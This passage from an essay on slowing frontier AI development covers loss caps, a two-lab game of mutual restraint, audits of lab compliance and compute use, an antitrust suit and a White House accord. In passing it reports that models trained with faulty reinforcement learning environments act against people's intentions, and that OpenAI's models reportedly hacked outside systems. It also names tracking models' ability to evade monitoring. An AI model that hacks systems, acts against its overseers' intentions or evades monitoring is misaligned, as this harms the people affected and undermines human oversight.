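The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would lead labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where models practice tasks, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the cap could make models less safe at any given level of capability. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that labs could use a slowdown to find better ways to train.

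Kaplan wants labs to track not only loss but also the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these measures with Amodei's idea of a waiting period after each new model finishes training. The added measures come closer than loss to measuring the danger, but they are harder to turn into a fixed number. METR warned in the title of its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

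### What a rival can verify

In the two-lab game, a lab keeps the limit by staying out of the next run. With a run worth 14 and a penalty of 3 for falling behind, a lab goes ahead if it sees at least a 2/9 chance that its rival will. So it keeps the limit only if it is more than 7/9 (about 78 percent) sure that its rival will keep it too.

Suppose a lab starts out 60 percent sure, and then an auditor clears its rival. If the auditor clears 95 percent of labs that keep the limit and 30 percent of labs that break it, the first lab's confidence rises to

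$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.83$$

and it stays out. But if labs learn to disguise their losses so well that the auditor also clears 80 percent of the violators, its confidence reaches only 64 percent, and it goes ahead. The agreement can fail in this way even if both labs would have kept it, so the possibility of manipulation matters even when nobody is manipulating anything.

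Rivals can do little to check a loss that a lab measures on its own code. The same limit would also mean different things at different companies because their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic would seem closer to any fixed limit. A shared test set and a correction for text length would solve this, but Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a lab had complied. An independent judge would also have to be sure that the lab had submitted its best model, and measuring one model's loss can't rule out that the lab has a better one.

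An auditor could look for hidden training runs by accounting for all of a lab's chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every chip-hour, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their example, a company uses 66 percent of its compute to develop more capable AI without pacing. With pacing, it uses 20 percent for that and 51 percent to serve customers. They concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would face great pressure to mislabel work or use outside compute. With stronger auditing, they think the error could stay around 6 percent.

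Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how a lab divides its compute, along with measures of how much research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a rival has little reason to accept it without an outside check. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access to its internal systems so they can verify such figures.

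The first results of closer access were mixed. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but it leaves rivals to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of this evidence. Verification would then require every lab to trust the same auditor, which would need enough access to detect cheating and would have to keep what it learned confidential.

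### The lawsuit, the accord and the delay

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The law that protected the chip roadmap covers joint research, but it may not cover a promise to do less research.

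A limit holds only if labs believe one another's promises, but the more convincing those promises are, the more they resemble the agreement that the subscribers allege in their suit. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that labs could adopt "individually". That may be safer legally, but a commitment that a lab can withdraw on its own gives its rivals less assurance.

Government backing could help with both problems. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact calling for four levels of checks, including outside reviews and supervision by an independent board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it leaves enforcement to the companies. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". A statement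 quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase presents the discussion of perplexity as a way to fulfill the accord's promise of common safety standards.

All six signers are American. American labs each know that if they stopped for half a year, they could lose most of their lead in cybersecurity, where the best Chinese open-weight model is only six to seven months behind.

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down somewhat on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay postpones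 dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is at most about 7 percent of the length of the delay.

One likely reason for the small effect is that Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods through smaller-scale research and apply them all in January. Larsen and colleagues warn that a cap on loss would also lead labs to accumulate methods they weren't allowed to use. Someone could steal those methods, or a lab could apply them at once when the cap ended. OpenAI's sudden progress in 2026, after its flat years, may be an example.

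The delay may still have some value as a signal, because losing time makes Anthropic's calls for a slowdown more credible. However, a six-week delay would have to be strong evidence to raise a rival's confidence in Anthropic's restraint from 60 percent before the announcement to 78 percent after it.

### Would weaker returns make an agreement easier?

Labs give up less by stopping when the next run is worth less. In the two-lab game with the penalty of 3, stopping is worthwhile for a lab only if it is at least (V − 7)/9 confident that its rival will also stop, where V is the value of the run. This threshold falls from 78 percent for a run worth 14 to 44 percent for a run worth 11, and to 22 percent for a run worth 9. Concern about safety also lowers the threshold, because a lab that subtracts 3 for the danger of an unsafe model treats a run worth 14 as worth 11.

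But weaker returns can also make falling behind more dangerous. A lab that depends on investors may be unable to raise money without the best model, while a profitable lab would only lose some customers. If the penalty rises from 3 to 12, a run worth 11 requires 72 percent confidence instead of 44 percent, nearly as much as the run worth 14 did before. Financial pressure can cancel most of the benefit of having less to lose.

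A lab short of money might also cut back on testing or release a model too early, but a well-funded lab might do the same. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Investors had not abandoned OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion on the day the report appeared. Altman said the company would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

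The outcome probably depends on whether the technical or the financial returns to scaling weaken. If more pretraining compute stops lowering loss, labs would give up little by accepting a cap on it, but they would shift effort to reinforcement learning, which the cap would not limit. If models keep improving but earn too little, the danger remains, while labs have less money for safety work and more need to release a new product. Labs would therefore do better to agree on limits while they can still afford to delay a release.

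A slowdown that moves compute from research to customers, as in Dean and Larsen's example, could help labs pay for the data centers they have already ordered, but only while customers want the extra capacity. In a lasting economic decline, a lab would still owe money for chips it couldn't rent out, and it might see one more large training run as its best chance of recovering that money.
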